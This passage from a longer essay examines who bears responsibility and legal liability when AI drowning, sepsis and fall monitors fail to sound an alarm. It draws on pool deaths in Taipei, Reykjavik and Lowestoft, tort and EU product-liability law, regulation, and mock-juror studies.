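The most serious weakness is that after a death, five parties who each controlled one link may give the family five accounts of why the failure lay elsewhere. Each may have made only a small, forgivable mistake. The decision-support argument at least names one responsible person, the lifeguard. I think the operator should have to explain the whole chain instead, because it chose the monitor, hired the staff and wrote the procedures, and so is the only party connected to every link. Requiring that explanation doesn't mean the operator deserves all the blame.

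### A corner in Taipei

On 8 June 2026, Taipei city councillors questioned officials about the recent death of an 83-year-old man at the Da'an Sports Center, a privately managed public centre. According to ETtoday's *大安運動中心泳池「男躺池底溺斃」！體育局：AI偵測不到角落* (2026), another swimmer noticed a dark shape on the pool floor before a lifeguard jumped in and pulled the man out. The centre had announced an AI drowning monitor when it renovated in 2023. The head of the city's sports department said the monitor gave no alarm because the man was in a corner, which was a blind spot. She said the number of lifeguards met the rules. Legal authorities were investigating whether the lifeguards had been negligent.

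SETN's *砸錢裝AI防溺竟死角未叫！83歲翁溺水亡 議員轟：科技變奪命陷阱* (2026) and CNA's *大安運動中心溺斃案 北市：防溺偵防系統未發報* (2026) also place the death in a corner, but all three reports rely on the sports department. OECD's *AI Drowning Detection System Fails at Taipei Sports Center, Leading to Fatality*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says no alarm sounded because the man was in a blind spot and because his movements did not meet the criteria for an alarm. The blind spot is much better supported. Which explanation is right affects whether to ask who knew about the gap in the cameras' view or who chose the alarm criteria.

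The decision-support argument places responsibility on the lifeguards. Another swimmer saw the man, but a lifeguard on a chair may have had a worse view of that corner. Compliance with the staffing rules shows that the operator provided the required number of people, but not that one of them could see the corner.

Under the control principle, an investigator would first ask what each party knew about the blind spot. ukactive explains that under the international standard, the supplier must draw a plan of the covered and uncovered areas before it installs a system, and every trained member of staff must know them. If the Da'an lifeguards had such a plan, they had a particular reason to watch the corner. If they didn't, the maker or the operator had left them to rely on the absence of an alarm in an area the monitor didn't cover. One councillor complained that older swimmers tend to stay in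 the corners, in which case the uncovered area was where the monitor was most likely to be needed.

The city pressed the supplier to deal with the blind spots, which would be the first step under the control principle. Mayor Chiang Wan-an said people must come first, with AI in support, and promised more training so that lifeguards would not rely on screens. Training may well help, but it cannot remove the cameras' blind spots.

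### Six minutes in Reykjavik

In January 2021, a 31-year-old man died after lying for six minutes on the floor of the indoor pool at Sundhöll, a public baths in Reykjavik. Hafstað reports in *Pool Guest Was First to Detect Man in Distress* that one lifeguard was at the poolside and another in a tower, and that a guest raised the alarm. The baths had the SwimEye camera system, which has an adjustable delay initially set to 15 seconds. Investigators were still examining whether the system had failed.

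The decision-support argument is strongest here because six minutes is 24 times the monitor's initial delay and long enough for 36 ten-second scans of the pool.

For the same reason, a brief lapse is an unlikely explanation. Suppose each lifeguard had an even chance of noticing the man in any given minute, independently of the other. Both would then miss him for six minutes only about once in 4,000 cases. A lasting cause is more probable, such as glare on the water or a lifeguard who was busy elsewhere or not looking at all. The operator controls some of these causes and the lifeguards control others. The length of the submersion doesn't show which cause was present, so an investigator would need to know what each lifeguard could see and what else they had to do.

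It also doesn't show how the monitor failed. The cameras may not have detected the man, someone may have changed the delay, or an alarm may have gone off where nobody could hear it. Each of these would suggest that a different party was responsible.

Once an operator tells staff that a monitor is running, some of them will rely on it, so the operator has to keep it working or tell them that it isn't. This applies even if the monitor is voluntary, and a city official told reporters that pools didn't have to have such a system. If the lifeguards watched exactly as before, it is reasonable to argue that an operator should not be worse off for adding a voluntary safeguard, since others might then decide not to buy one.

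### A buoy in Lowestoft

Lowestoft is the one case in which staff may have controlled the part that failed. On 1 May 2026, a boy spent about three minutes under water at the Waterlane Leisure Centre in Suffolk, England, after the evening's swimming lessons. A member of the public alerted the staff, a lifeguard pulled him out and gave CPR, and he recovered fully. The operator, Everyone Active, later dismissed five workers, according to *Lifeguards sacked for AI botch job after boy almost drowned* (Siddell, 2026), a GB News report that draws on the Eastern Daily Press.

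The centre had a monitor with eight underwater cameras. Someone had reportedly left a buoy on its alert button, which stopped it from sounding. The same article says that a buoy had "blocked" the technology, so it isn't entirely clear how the buoy interfered. One dismissal letter, sent to a teenager who had not been working that day, cited breaches of safety practices, including "misuse of the drowning detection system". In late May, the five were seeking to appeal, and the local council expected its own investigation to be lengthy.

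If a lifeguard deliberately used a buoy to silence the alarm, both principles support blaming her. She knew what the button did and could easily have left it alone. Under the decision-support argument, she also still had to watch the water.

Under the control principle, responsibility also depends on why this was possible. A maker can design a button that works only for a few seconds at a time, or a system that warns a manager when someone holds the button down. An operator can check the alarm log, where it should be obvious if a noisy system suddenly goes quiet. If staff silence a monitor because of its false alarms, the operator should have heard their complaints long before anyone used a buoy to do it. It is not publicly known why this happened at Lowestoft.

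The dismissals can't by themselves show that the problem lay only with the staff. One of those dismissed was off duty on 1 May. He may have misused the system on other days, in which case blaming him for that could be fair. But if five people at one centre were misusing it, the practice was probably common enough for a manager to have noticed. Alternatively, the operator may have spread the blame too widely.

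### Dividing the duties in advance

An operator should settle these questions before it switches a monitor on, when nobody has to explain a death yet. The responder's duty is to watch, answer alarms, and report anything that prevents either. The other duties could be divided as follows.

| Duty | Main responsibility | What others must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | Operator, within the maker's limits | Maker: detection and false alarm rates at each setting |
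| Test on site | Operator | Maker: first full test, training and a clear manual |
| Notice decline | Operator at its site, maker across all sites | Each gives the other its data |
| Announce outages | Maker builds the warning, operator plans the response | Responders confirm that they have received it |
| Staff the response | Operator | Responders report when they can't keep up |
| Review misses | Operator, with an outsider after a death | Maker: logs and an explanation of the score |

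Much of this matches existing pool guidance. ukactive found that most duties fall on operators, but designers and makers have some too. A designer should avoid shapes, slides and floor colours that hide a body. The supplier must run the full test within three months of starting to commission the system, and its manual must describe the system's limits. The main weakness is enforcement. The standard requires operators to keep 30 days of alarm data, but nobody checks that they do.

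#### Locked settings and local ones

The international standard requires a pool monitor's alarm delay to be locked. This protects swimmers by preventing tired staff from lengthening the delay to get fewer alarms. It also means that test results still apply later, because the delay hasn't changed since the test. Locking the delay has little downside, because most of what determines a safe delay, such as how long a person can survive under water, is the same in every pool.

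A locked threshold makes less sense in a hospital, because the right setting depends on how common sepsis is there and how many nurses can respond. Suppose the maker locks the best threshold from the earlier worked example, where one check in 10,000 was an emergency, and sells the monitor to a ward where emergencies are ten times as common. The monitor will miss 233 of every 1,000 emergencies there, while the best threshold for that ward would miss 67. The ward's lower threshold would give nearly six times as many false alarms, but by the example's weighting of benefits and harms, keeping the locked one would lose about an eighth of the monitor's value.

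Hospitals should choose the alarm threshold, but one nurse or manager shouldn't do it alone in the middle of a shift. A committee that includes the people who answer the alarms could pick a setting within the maker's range, record its reasons and review the setting on a fixed date. The written record is important because people remember decisions differently after bad publicity. Makers can't fairly criticise a threshold within the range they recommend, as Epic did after the Michigan study.

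Pools could use a similar compromise for settings that need to vary. When staff switch off detection in one area for a rescue drill, for example, the system can limit how long it stays off and record who switched it off.

#### Noticing that a monitor has got worse

A monitor can pass every test when it is new and then perform worse because conditions change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alarms in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was giving false alarms.

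That kind of decline is fairly easy to notice because staff hear it. A fall in the detection rate is more dangerous because it makes a ward or pool quieter, which staff may mistake for an improvement, so someone has to check for it.

At a pool, the daily dummy test can provide the evidence if staff keep a running score, using the cumulative-sum method that a monitor can also use to detect emergencies. Suppose the dummy normally sets off an alarm in 95% of tests, and a fault reduces this to 70%. Each failed test adds 1.8 to the score and each success subtracts 0.3, but the score never goes below zero. If the pool calls the maker when the score reaches 5.9, it will make at most about one needless call a year and will notice the fault after about 18 days on average. A pool that relied on the six-monthly test would wait three months on average just for the next test.

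Makers are better placed to spot a fault that affects many sites. Two failed tests in a month at one pool are weak evidence of a problem, but two failures at each of 40 pools after the same software update are strong evidence. The maker should announce every update in advance so that operators can test again, and tell all its customers when one of them finds a fault.

#### Outages and failed tests

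The standard requires staff to "take appropriate actions" when a system fails a test, but ukactive points out that it doesn't define them. An operator should decide what they are before a failure happens. If it removed a lifeguard because of the monitor and runs the pool as usual when the monitor is off, it keeps the saving while swimmers and the remaining poolside staff bear the risk.

The duty manager should have the authority to close the pool without asking anyone. Otherwise, she is responsible for a decision that a regional office worried about lost income could block.

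On a ward, an outage notice should go to the nurse in charge and appear wherever the score normally does, because a message to the hospital's computer department won't make anybody check on a patient.

#### Reviewing the silences

The easiest misses to record are rescues made without an alarm. When a lifeguard pulls out a swimmer the monitor didn't flag, she should report it that day, and the operator should save the video and send it to the maker. In a hospital, the equivalent is a patient who starts treatment for sepsis without having set off an alarm.

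Prompt reporting matters because footage may be deleted. At Bangor Aurora's pool, the operator deletes it after seven days unless it is evidence of an incident that needs investigation. This protects swimmers' privacy and is a sensible limit if staff report promptly. But if a parent complains after ten days that her child struggled unnoticed, nobody will be able to check the footage.

People are less likely to report misses if they expect punishment. After Lowestoft, a lifeguard at another pool who finds a buoy on a button may remove it and keep quiet. Operators could promise not to discipline anyone for reporting a silent alarm or their own honest lapse, while still disciplining staff who falsify tests or disable a monitor. The promise will let some careless people off lightly, but it is probably worth making because misses are so rare that a pool needs the evidence from every one.

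After a death, an outsider should lead the review, because the operator would otherwise be judging its own staffing and choice of monitor. The family should learn whether the monitor was working, whether it had the person in view, what score it gave, and whether an alarm reached anyone.

### What to tell the people being watched

In Taipei, Reykjavik and Lowestoft, a swimmer or another member of the public raised the alarm. These cases show that other swimmers are a last safeguard, which an operator should avoid weakening. They don't show that the public watches better than lifeguards do, because when the monitor and the lifeguards have both missed someone, the person who finds them will almost always be somebody else.

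Bangor Aurora's notices tell customers that cameras and a drowning detection system are operating for health and safety. That addresses privacy, but a parent might reasonably take it as a reason to stop watching their child. A more useful sign would say that the system can miss people, show the areas it doesn't cover, and ask swimmers to shout for a lifeguard if anyone is lying still or struggling. A swimmer with epilepsy could then choose a lane the system covers. If the pool has no lifeguards, the sign should say so, and also say who will come when an alarm sounds and what happens when the system is off.

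Hospital patients need to know that a silent monitor doesn't mean they are well, and that they or their relatives should call a nurse if the patient feels worse. A relative may notice that a patient is "not himself" before any measurement changes.

Knowing how a fall monitor works matters more for someone who lives alone, because there may be nobody else to notice a fall. Before relying on one, she should know which falls it tends to miss, when it is off or out of range, whom it calls, and whether that person has a key. Her family should be told the same things, ideally with her present, so they can agree who will check on her when the monitor can't.

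## Who is legally liable when no alarm sounds

A family seeking compensation after a monitor failed to sound an alarm has to prove a case against a particular person or company. A claim against an operator, lifeguard or nurse is usually for negligence, so the family must show that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and did not take reasonable care. A claim against the maker is usually for product liability, so the family must show that the monitor was defective but not that anyone was careless. In both cases they must also show that a timely alarm would probably have changed the outcome, and "probably" normally means more likely than not.

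In the invented pool death in the previous section, a software update had stopped the monitor from detecting bodies in one corner, and the duty manager had signed for 30 daily tests he never did. The operator owed its swimmers a duty of care, and the false records are good evidence that it breached that duty. But 30 tests would have had only a 72% chance of exposing the fault. If a swimmer whose heart stops has a 60% chance of surviving when an alarm sounds promptly, the chance that proper testing would have saved him is 0.72 × 0.6, or 43%. That is less than half, so the claim against the operator fails. The claim against the maker doesn't depend on the tests, so the family only has to show the 60% chance of survival with a prompt alarm, and can win.

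Judges seldom multiply probabilities like this. One who thought both steps likely might well find for the family on both claims.

### Would an alarm have made a difference?

In the 1960s an English hospital sent home a night watchman who was vomiting after drinking tea, and he died of arsenic poisoning. The court found the hospital negligent but awarded his widow nothing, because he would almost certainly have died even with prompt treatment.

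Sepsis claims can fail in the same way, even when delay kills many patients. Suppose 20 of every 100 septic patients die when the monitor is silent, and 15 of every 100 would die with a timely alarm. The silence then accounts for five of the 20 deaths, but nobody can tell which five, so each family can show only a 25% chance that an alarm would have saved their relative. In general, that chance is

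1 − (risk of death with an alarm ÷ risk of death without one)

The chance that a missing alarm caused a patient's death is more than half only if the missing alarm more than doubled the risk of death. In the SCREEN trial, the adjusted risk of death was 15% lower with alarms. Even if that is right, the chance that a missing alarm caused the death is about 15% in an average case, far too low for the family to win. A family needs evidence about the particular patient, such as a blood pressure that was already dangerously low at noon and that nobody treated until the evening.

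Some courts compensate people for losing a chance. In 1983 Washington State's Supreme Court allowed a claim over a late cancer diagnosis that had cut a man's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. In 2005 Britain's House of Lords rejected a similar claim by a man whose chance of a cure had fallen from 42% to 25%. The British rule is simpler, but a hospital could repeatedly deprive patients of a 40% chance without ever paying them compensation.

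Causation is easier to prove when a healthy child loses her footing in shallow water, since she would very probably have survived if someone had lifted her out within a minute. It can also be easier to prove after a fall. If a woman breaks her hip and lies on the floor all night because her watch didn't call anyone, her family can claim for the pressure sores and dehydration caused by the wait, even though the watch didn't cause the fracture.

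#### What the logs need to contain

The victim's family usually has to rely on records that the operator or maker holds. A log that lists only alarms won't help them find out why none sounded, because it will be blank whether the camera was blocked, the score was too low, the software crashed or the network lost the message. To tell these causes apart, they need a log that records whether each sensor was working and what scores the software gave, including those below the threshold.

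Such a log can protect an operator too. Athletic Business published an opinion piece by an employee of the first North American university to install the Poseidon system. It describes a man in his thirties who drowned while swimming laps at a public pool in the United States. Nobody had an objective record of how long he was under water, and the verdict against the pool was well above the $500,000 the piece gives as the average. The writer argues that a detection system would have documented the timeline. That record could have helped the pool if he had been under for 40 seconds, but it would have hurt it badly if he had been under for six minutes.

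### Running a monitor badly

A family will usually sue the lifeguard's or nurse's employer, because employers generally have to pay for their staff's negligence at work and are more likely to have insurance. A criminal investigation can focus on the lifeguard instead. *Underwater surveillance technology*, by the British law firm Kennedys, reports that where pools have underwater cameras, possible criticism after an incident falls mainly on the lifeguard, since operators tend to have detailed written procedures. Investigators may question the lifeguard under caution about section 7 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employees to take reasonable care. Operators have their own duty under section 3. ukactive adds that corporate manslaughter law could apply if there were serious management failures.

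Under the American rule of negligent undertaking, a pool operator that chooses to buy a monitor can face liability it would not have faced without one. Someone who voluntarily takes on a task that protects others must do it with reasonable care, and is liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the risk or if the harm happens because someone relied on them.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar failure to warn in *Indian Towing* (1955). The light in a Coast Guard lighthouse had gone out, and a tug ran a barge aground. The court held that the Coast Guard didn't have to provide the light, but once it had done so and sailors had come to rely on it, the Coast Guard had to take care to keep the light working and, if it failed, to discover the failure and then repair the light or warn people.

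The two conditions protect an operator that adds a monitor and changes nothing else, because swimmers are no worse off than before if it breaks. But if the operator removed a lifeguard because of the monitor, a careless failure leaves swimmers at greater risk, which meets one of the conditions. A daughter who stopped phoning her father every evening because a company had promised to watch for falls relied on that promise, which meets the other. The American rule also covers a customer's reliance on behalf of others, so a maker that carelessly runs a monitoring service for a pool can be liable to a swimmer who has never heard of the service.

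The case is harder when a lifeguard watches less closely because the monitor is silent. The swimmer hasn't relied on the monitor, but it may still have made him less safe. His family would have to prove that the lifeguard's attention had dropped, and as earlier sections showed, she may not have noticed this herself.

The undertaking rule may not matter much for a pool, because the operator already has to take reasonable care of its visitors. It matters more for a company that watches people in their own homes. English courts reached a comparable result in *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), where an ambulance service was liable for an unexplained delay after it accepted a call for a woman with asthma. The caller had been told an ambulance was coming and would otherwise have found another way to get her to hospital. A fall-alarm centre that accepts a signal and then forgets it would have a weak defence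 for the same reason. But if its device never sends a signal, the centre has accepted nothing, and the claim has to be about the device or how the company maintained it.

### Can it be negligent to have no monitor?

In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. They had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held that this was no defence, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same argument, a swimming pool's operator could be negligent for having no monitor even if most other pools had none.

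In 2014 California's Supreme Court held that a large shop had no general duty to keep a defibrillator for customers whose hearts stopped. One reason for courts to be cautious about imposing such duties is that a judge sees the person a device might have saved but not the false alarms it might have raised for others. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held that eye doctors were negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although the disease affected only about one in 25,000 people her age and the profession didn't routinely test them. Critics objected that a positive result in someone so young would usually be false.

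Hand later suggested weighing the cost of a precaution against the probability of harm multiplied by its size, which is close to the expected-cost rule. Suppose a pool has one death per 100 years of operation and a monitor would prevent half of them. If a court valued a life at £2 million, the monitor would be worth £10,000 a year, plus the value of preventing brain injuries. At a pool with one death per 1,000 years, it would be worth a tenth of that. The operator of a busy pool with poor sightlines might therefore be negligent for not having a monitor, even if the operator of a small pool with clear sightlines would not be.

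Two coroners have pointed to underwater detection systems after deaths at pools that didn't have them. After Anthony Cleon Grant's death in London, which the investigation found was preventable, the coroner wrote to the pool's management company and the Royal Life Saving Society. According to Aquatics International, she noted that lifeguards could have rotated more often, more than one could have been at the poolside, and a detection system could have alerted staff sooner.

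RNZ's *Child's death a stark reminder of speed of drowning* (2025) describes the other case. In July 2020 Gerrard-Junior Raunga Williams-Boglieka, aged seven, spun round about 50 times in metre-deep water at a public pool in Whanganui, New Zealand. He lost his balance and floated face down for about three minutes before a member of the public alerted a lifeguard. The coroner, Robin Kay, recommended an extra lifeguard and an AI system that sends alerts to smartwatches. The council added the lifeguard, took down partitions that blocked the view and began gathering information on AI systems.

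Neither coroner decided that the lack of a monitor was negligent, and an inquest in England isn't allowed to decide civil liability. In Whanganui the workplace regulator found no failings in how the pool operated, and the coroner found that the lifeguards were properly trained and that their number was consistent with industry guidelines. Kay also said that several factors had contributed and that without any one of them the boy would probably have survived. One was that nobody saw him get into trouble, and a second lifeguard or a suitable monitor might have changed that. A system that detects only bodies on the floor might not have, because he was floating. (His family could not have sued for ordinary compensation in any case, since New Zealand replaced most injury claims with a public no-fault scheme.)

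These recommendations still help future claimants, because an operator that has received one can't easily say that it didn't know about the technology or couldn't have foreseen the risk. It would need a reason for not using a monitor, such as a written comparison showing that another lifeguard would do more good for the same money.

### Suing the maker in Europe

European Union product liability law is about to change in ways that favour the families of people who die after a monitor fails to sound an alarm. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May). Monitors already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, although an update that substantially modifies a monitor may bring it under the new ones.

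The directive treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. For products whose purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. The European Union's explanatory notes give a smoke alarm as an example of such a product.

A single miss won't necessarily prove a defect. The family can argue that the monitor failed at its only task. The maker can reply that no monitor catches every emergency and that the international pool standard requires it to detect only 80% of test submersions. A court then has to decide what detection rate the public is entitled to expect, which may be higher than 80%. The maker's advertising counts here, so promising "total coverage" weakens its defence. Nor can the maker avoid liability just by listing every limitation in the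 manual, because, according to the notes, warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe.

According to the notes, a product that relies on the internet and becomes unsafe when the connection fails could be defective, which matters for a pool system that analyses its images in the cloud. In the notes, foreseeable use also includes mistakes that people make through lack of concentration. A maker may therefore have to design for a lifeguard who relaxes when the monitor is silent, as research has shown people do.

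#### Who has to prove what

The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive gives them several kinds of help:

| If the family shows | The court |
|---|---|
| A plausible claim | Can make the maker disclose relevant evidence it holds |
| That the maker withheld evidence it had to disclose | Presumes a defect |
| A breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Presumes a defect |
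| A defect, and harm typical of that defect | Presumes that the defect caused the harm |
| Excessive technical difficulty, and that a defect or causal link is likely | Presumes whichever the family couldn't prove |

The maker can rebut each presumption. But one of them, that a defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect, could decide many cases in which no alarm sounded. Drowning is the harm one would expect from a defective drowning monitor, so once the family in the invented case had proved that the update was faulty, the maker would have to show that an alarm would not have saved the swimmer. The presumption could also help in a sepsis claim, though the maker would reply that many patients die of sepsis even with prompt treatment.

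A court also presumes a defect if EU or national law requires a product to be able to record its operation and it can't. But the presumption for withheld evidence covers only evidence the defendant has, and the pool's operator often holds the recordings instead of the maker. A family has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable, while the pool standard requires data to be kept for only 30 days. The log may be deleted before the family finds a lawyer unless someone saves it soon after the death.

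Makers stay liable for defects introduced by their own software updates. Proving that a lifeguard was also careless doesn't reduce what a maker owes the victim's family, although the maker may be able to recover part of the money from the lifeguard's employer. The victim's own fault can reduce the payment, so the maker of a fall monitor could argue that the wearer ignored a warning to charge it.

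The directive treats someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer only if the change is outside the original manufacturer's control. A hospital that retrains a sepsis model could therefore become its legal manufacturer, but if the original manufacturer authorised the retraining, that company probably remains the manufacturer.

All this depends on national laws, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. A family normally can't sue a private company directly under an EU directive, so in a country that misses the deadline they may have to wait for the national law. The directive doesn't cover British pools,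 where claims still depend on a 1987 Act that Parliament passed with physical goods in mind.

### What a disclaimer can do

Alarm companies have long used contracts to limit what they pay when an alarm fails, often to a few hundred dollars or a share of the annual fee. They argue that they sell a cheap service and can't insure every customer's building. American courts often enforce these limits for property damage from ordinary carelessness, because the customer can buy insurance, but they are much less willing to protect a reckless company. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), where a monitoring company had failed to pass on a fire signal, New York's highest court held that such clauses can't excuse gross negligence.

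Companies find it harder to limit liability for injury and death. In the United Kingdom, a business can't use a contract term or a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Most American states presume that a term limiting damages for injuries from consumer goods is unconscionable. In 1963, California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission. Under the new directive, no contract can limit the maker's liability to the injured person.

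The wording can still matter. "This watch cannot detect all falls" describes the product and may affect how far a buyer can reasonably rely on it. Courts are more suspicious of "We are not liable if this watch fails", which is meant to remove a legal right.

Swimmers and hospital patients rarely have a contract with the monitor's maker, so the contract between the maker and the operator mostly decides which company ultimately pays. ukactive explains that for pools, this contract includes a plan of the areas the cameras do and don't cover. If a swimmer dies in a corner marked as uncovered, the operator will find it hard to blame the maker. If the plan showed the corner as covered, the operator may be able to recover from the maker what it paid the family.

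### What regulators require

Regulators can require a monitor's maker or operator to act before anyone dies, and a breach of their rules can later help a claimant in court. The rules that apply depend heavily on how the law classifies the monitor.

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including automatic logging, human oversight and information for users about accuracy. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses the Act lists, which include sorting emergency calls, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

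The law firm Cooley gives a later date, 2 August 2030, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could affect public hospitals. Cooley also says that a model lawfully sold before its deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly. An old sepsis model could therefore remain exempt for years, while an improved version would have to comply.

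A sepsis monitor will usually be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A pool monitor is harder to classify. Draft guidelines from the European Commission cover safety components of products regulated under a list of EU laws. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, reports that a safety function may include detecting dangerous situations, but a swimming pool isn't obviously a product covered by those laws. A camera system that detects drowning might not be subject to duties that apply to software for screening job applicants.

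#### American rules on decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate some software that only helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions for this exemption. The last is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA considers sepsis alarms to fail this test. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, say that software which detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician is a medical device. The new guidance moved urgency from the third condition to the fourth, but the result for alarms is the same. A tool that estimates someone's long-term risk of a heart attack or similar event can avoid active regulation,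 but one that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours can't.

Faruq and Deoras's reasoning also weakens the decision-support argument from the previous section. They say that people over-rely on automated systems more when they have to act urgently, because they have no time to consider other information. They count failing to act without a prompt as over-reliance too. On that view, a maker can't assume that a nurse's own judgement will make up for an alarm its software didn't raise.

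The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't cover every watch. Activity monitors that a company doesn't market for a medical purpose aren't medical devices, so two watches with the same sensors may come under different rules because their makers market them differently.

Regulation can also protect a maker from some lawsuits. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the FDA's full approval process blocks many claims under state law. The Court had earlier allowed claims over a device that took a quicker route, common for software, which requires showing that the device is similar to an existing product.

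#### British pool guidance

In Britain, the main guidance for pool operators is HSG179, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Operators may comply with the law in other ways, but HSE's *Swimming pool safety management* says that regulators treat HSG179 as the standard a well-managed pool should achieve. According to ukactive, HSG179 warns operators not to assume that a system will detect every drowning unless the manufacturer can guarantee it. No careful manufacturer would give that guarantee, so an operator that plans its staffing on the assumption that the monitor will detect every drowning has ignored a written warning.

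HSG179 encourages pool operators to use technology where nobody watches constantly from the poolside. The operator of a hotel pool without lifeguards would therefore find it harder to justify having no monitor than the operator of a public pool with three lifeguards.

### How jurors judge a doctor who agreed with the AI

In American courts, ordinary people often decide whether a doctor was negligent. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein, who also led the study of misleading chest X-ray results, and his colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public considered invented lawsuits in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what they heard about AI. These are the results for the brain bleed:

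| What participants heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, plus how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

If the AI had also missed the bleed, that helped the radiologist's defence only slightly, if at all. With at most about 270 people in each group, the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be chance. The effect was much larger, and hurt the defence, when the AI had caught the bleed.

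Bernstein's explanation is that people think AI is nearly perfect until they hear its error rate, and then sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it. That makes sense when the AI found the bleed, but it doesn't explain why the error rate also helped radiologists who had agreed with the AI. Participants may instead have taken a low error rate to mean that the AI was usually right, so a bleed it missed must have been hard to see.

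Lawyers will be able to choose an error rate that makes a nurse who trusted a silent monitor look either reasonable or reckless. In the 2021 Michigan study of the first Epic Sepsis Model, only 5.4% of hospital stays without an alarm involved sepsis, which supports the nurse. But the model also missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, which counts against her. The first figure is low mainly because most patients don't have sepsis, so jurors should hear both.

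The order in which the doctor and the AI look at a scan may also affect liability. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up study that gave nearly 300 mock jurors a case in which the AI had flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. Jurors were more lenient when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than when the radiologist had read it only afterward. AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether this would help when the AI misses the problem and no alarm sounds.

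These results probably apply best to a doctor who sees a low sepsis score and sends a patient home. They are a weaker guide for a lifeguard. A radiologist gets an explicit answer about the image in front of her, while a lifeguard gets no message and has to watch a whole pool. Jurors might excuse the lifeguard because the swimmer was hard to see, or blame her more because they assume a body on the pool floor is obvious. The study also can't show how people would divide blame between a lifeguard, her employer and the monitor's maker, because its participants judged a doctor. In England, judges decide nearly all such claims without a jury.

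### Does liability push thresholds too low?

When a monitor misses an emergency and the person dies, the family has an obvious reason to sue. People harmed by false alarms are harder to identify. A patient who catches a gut infection after needless antibiotics may never connect it with an alarm, and a caller who waits longer for an ambulance won't know that a false alarm from a stranger's watch caused the delay. Makers and operators therefore probably pay for a much larger share of the harm from misses than of the harm from false alarms.

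In the worked example on thresholds, a true alarm did 1,000 units of good and a false alarm did 1 unit of harm. The best threshold caught 77 emergencies out of 100 and gave 11,700 false alarms. Suppose whoever sets the threshold must pay for all the harm from misses but only a tenth of the harm from false alarms. Their cheapest threshold catches 93 emergencies but gives about 67,000 false alarms. By the example's weighting, the added false alarms harm other people more than the 16 extra detections help, and total net good falls from 65,000 units to about 27,000.

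The mock-juror results suggest that an operator can also face pressure to have fewer alarms, because an alarm that staff didn't act on looks worse in court than no alarm. Suppose the patient's side wins 75% of cases after an ignored alarm and 50% when no alarm sounded. If a share r of true alarms leads to a successful rescue, the operator's chance of losing a lawsuit after a true alarm is 0.75 × (1 − r), which is below 50% only if r is more than a third. A hospital whose alarms seldom lead to a rescue could therefore reduce its legal risk by having fewer alarms or by not buying the monitor.

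The maker's position is different because once an alarm sounds, the dispute usually shifts to whether staff responded. Liability therefore probably lowers thresholds most where the maker sets them, as it usually does for pool monitors and watches, and has a more mixed effect in hospitals, though nobody seems to have tested this. Customers tired of false alarms also push makers to raise thresholds.

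Standards can partly make up for the missing penalty for false alarms. The existing pool standard limits them to five a day whether or not anyone sues, so a maker that lowers its threshold too far will fail it. Hospitals have no comparable limit for sepsis alarms. A hospital's best protection is probably the written record recommended in the previous section, which shows how many misses and false alarms its committee expected at each threshold and why it chose the one it did. A court can then judge those reasons by what the committee knew at the time. Whether a lower threshold would have caught a particular patient's sepsis is a poor test of negligence on its own, because the answer will nearly always be yes.
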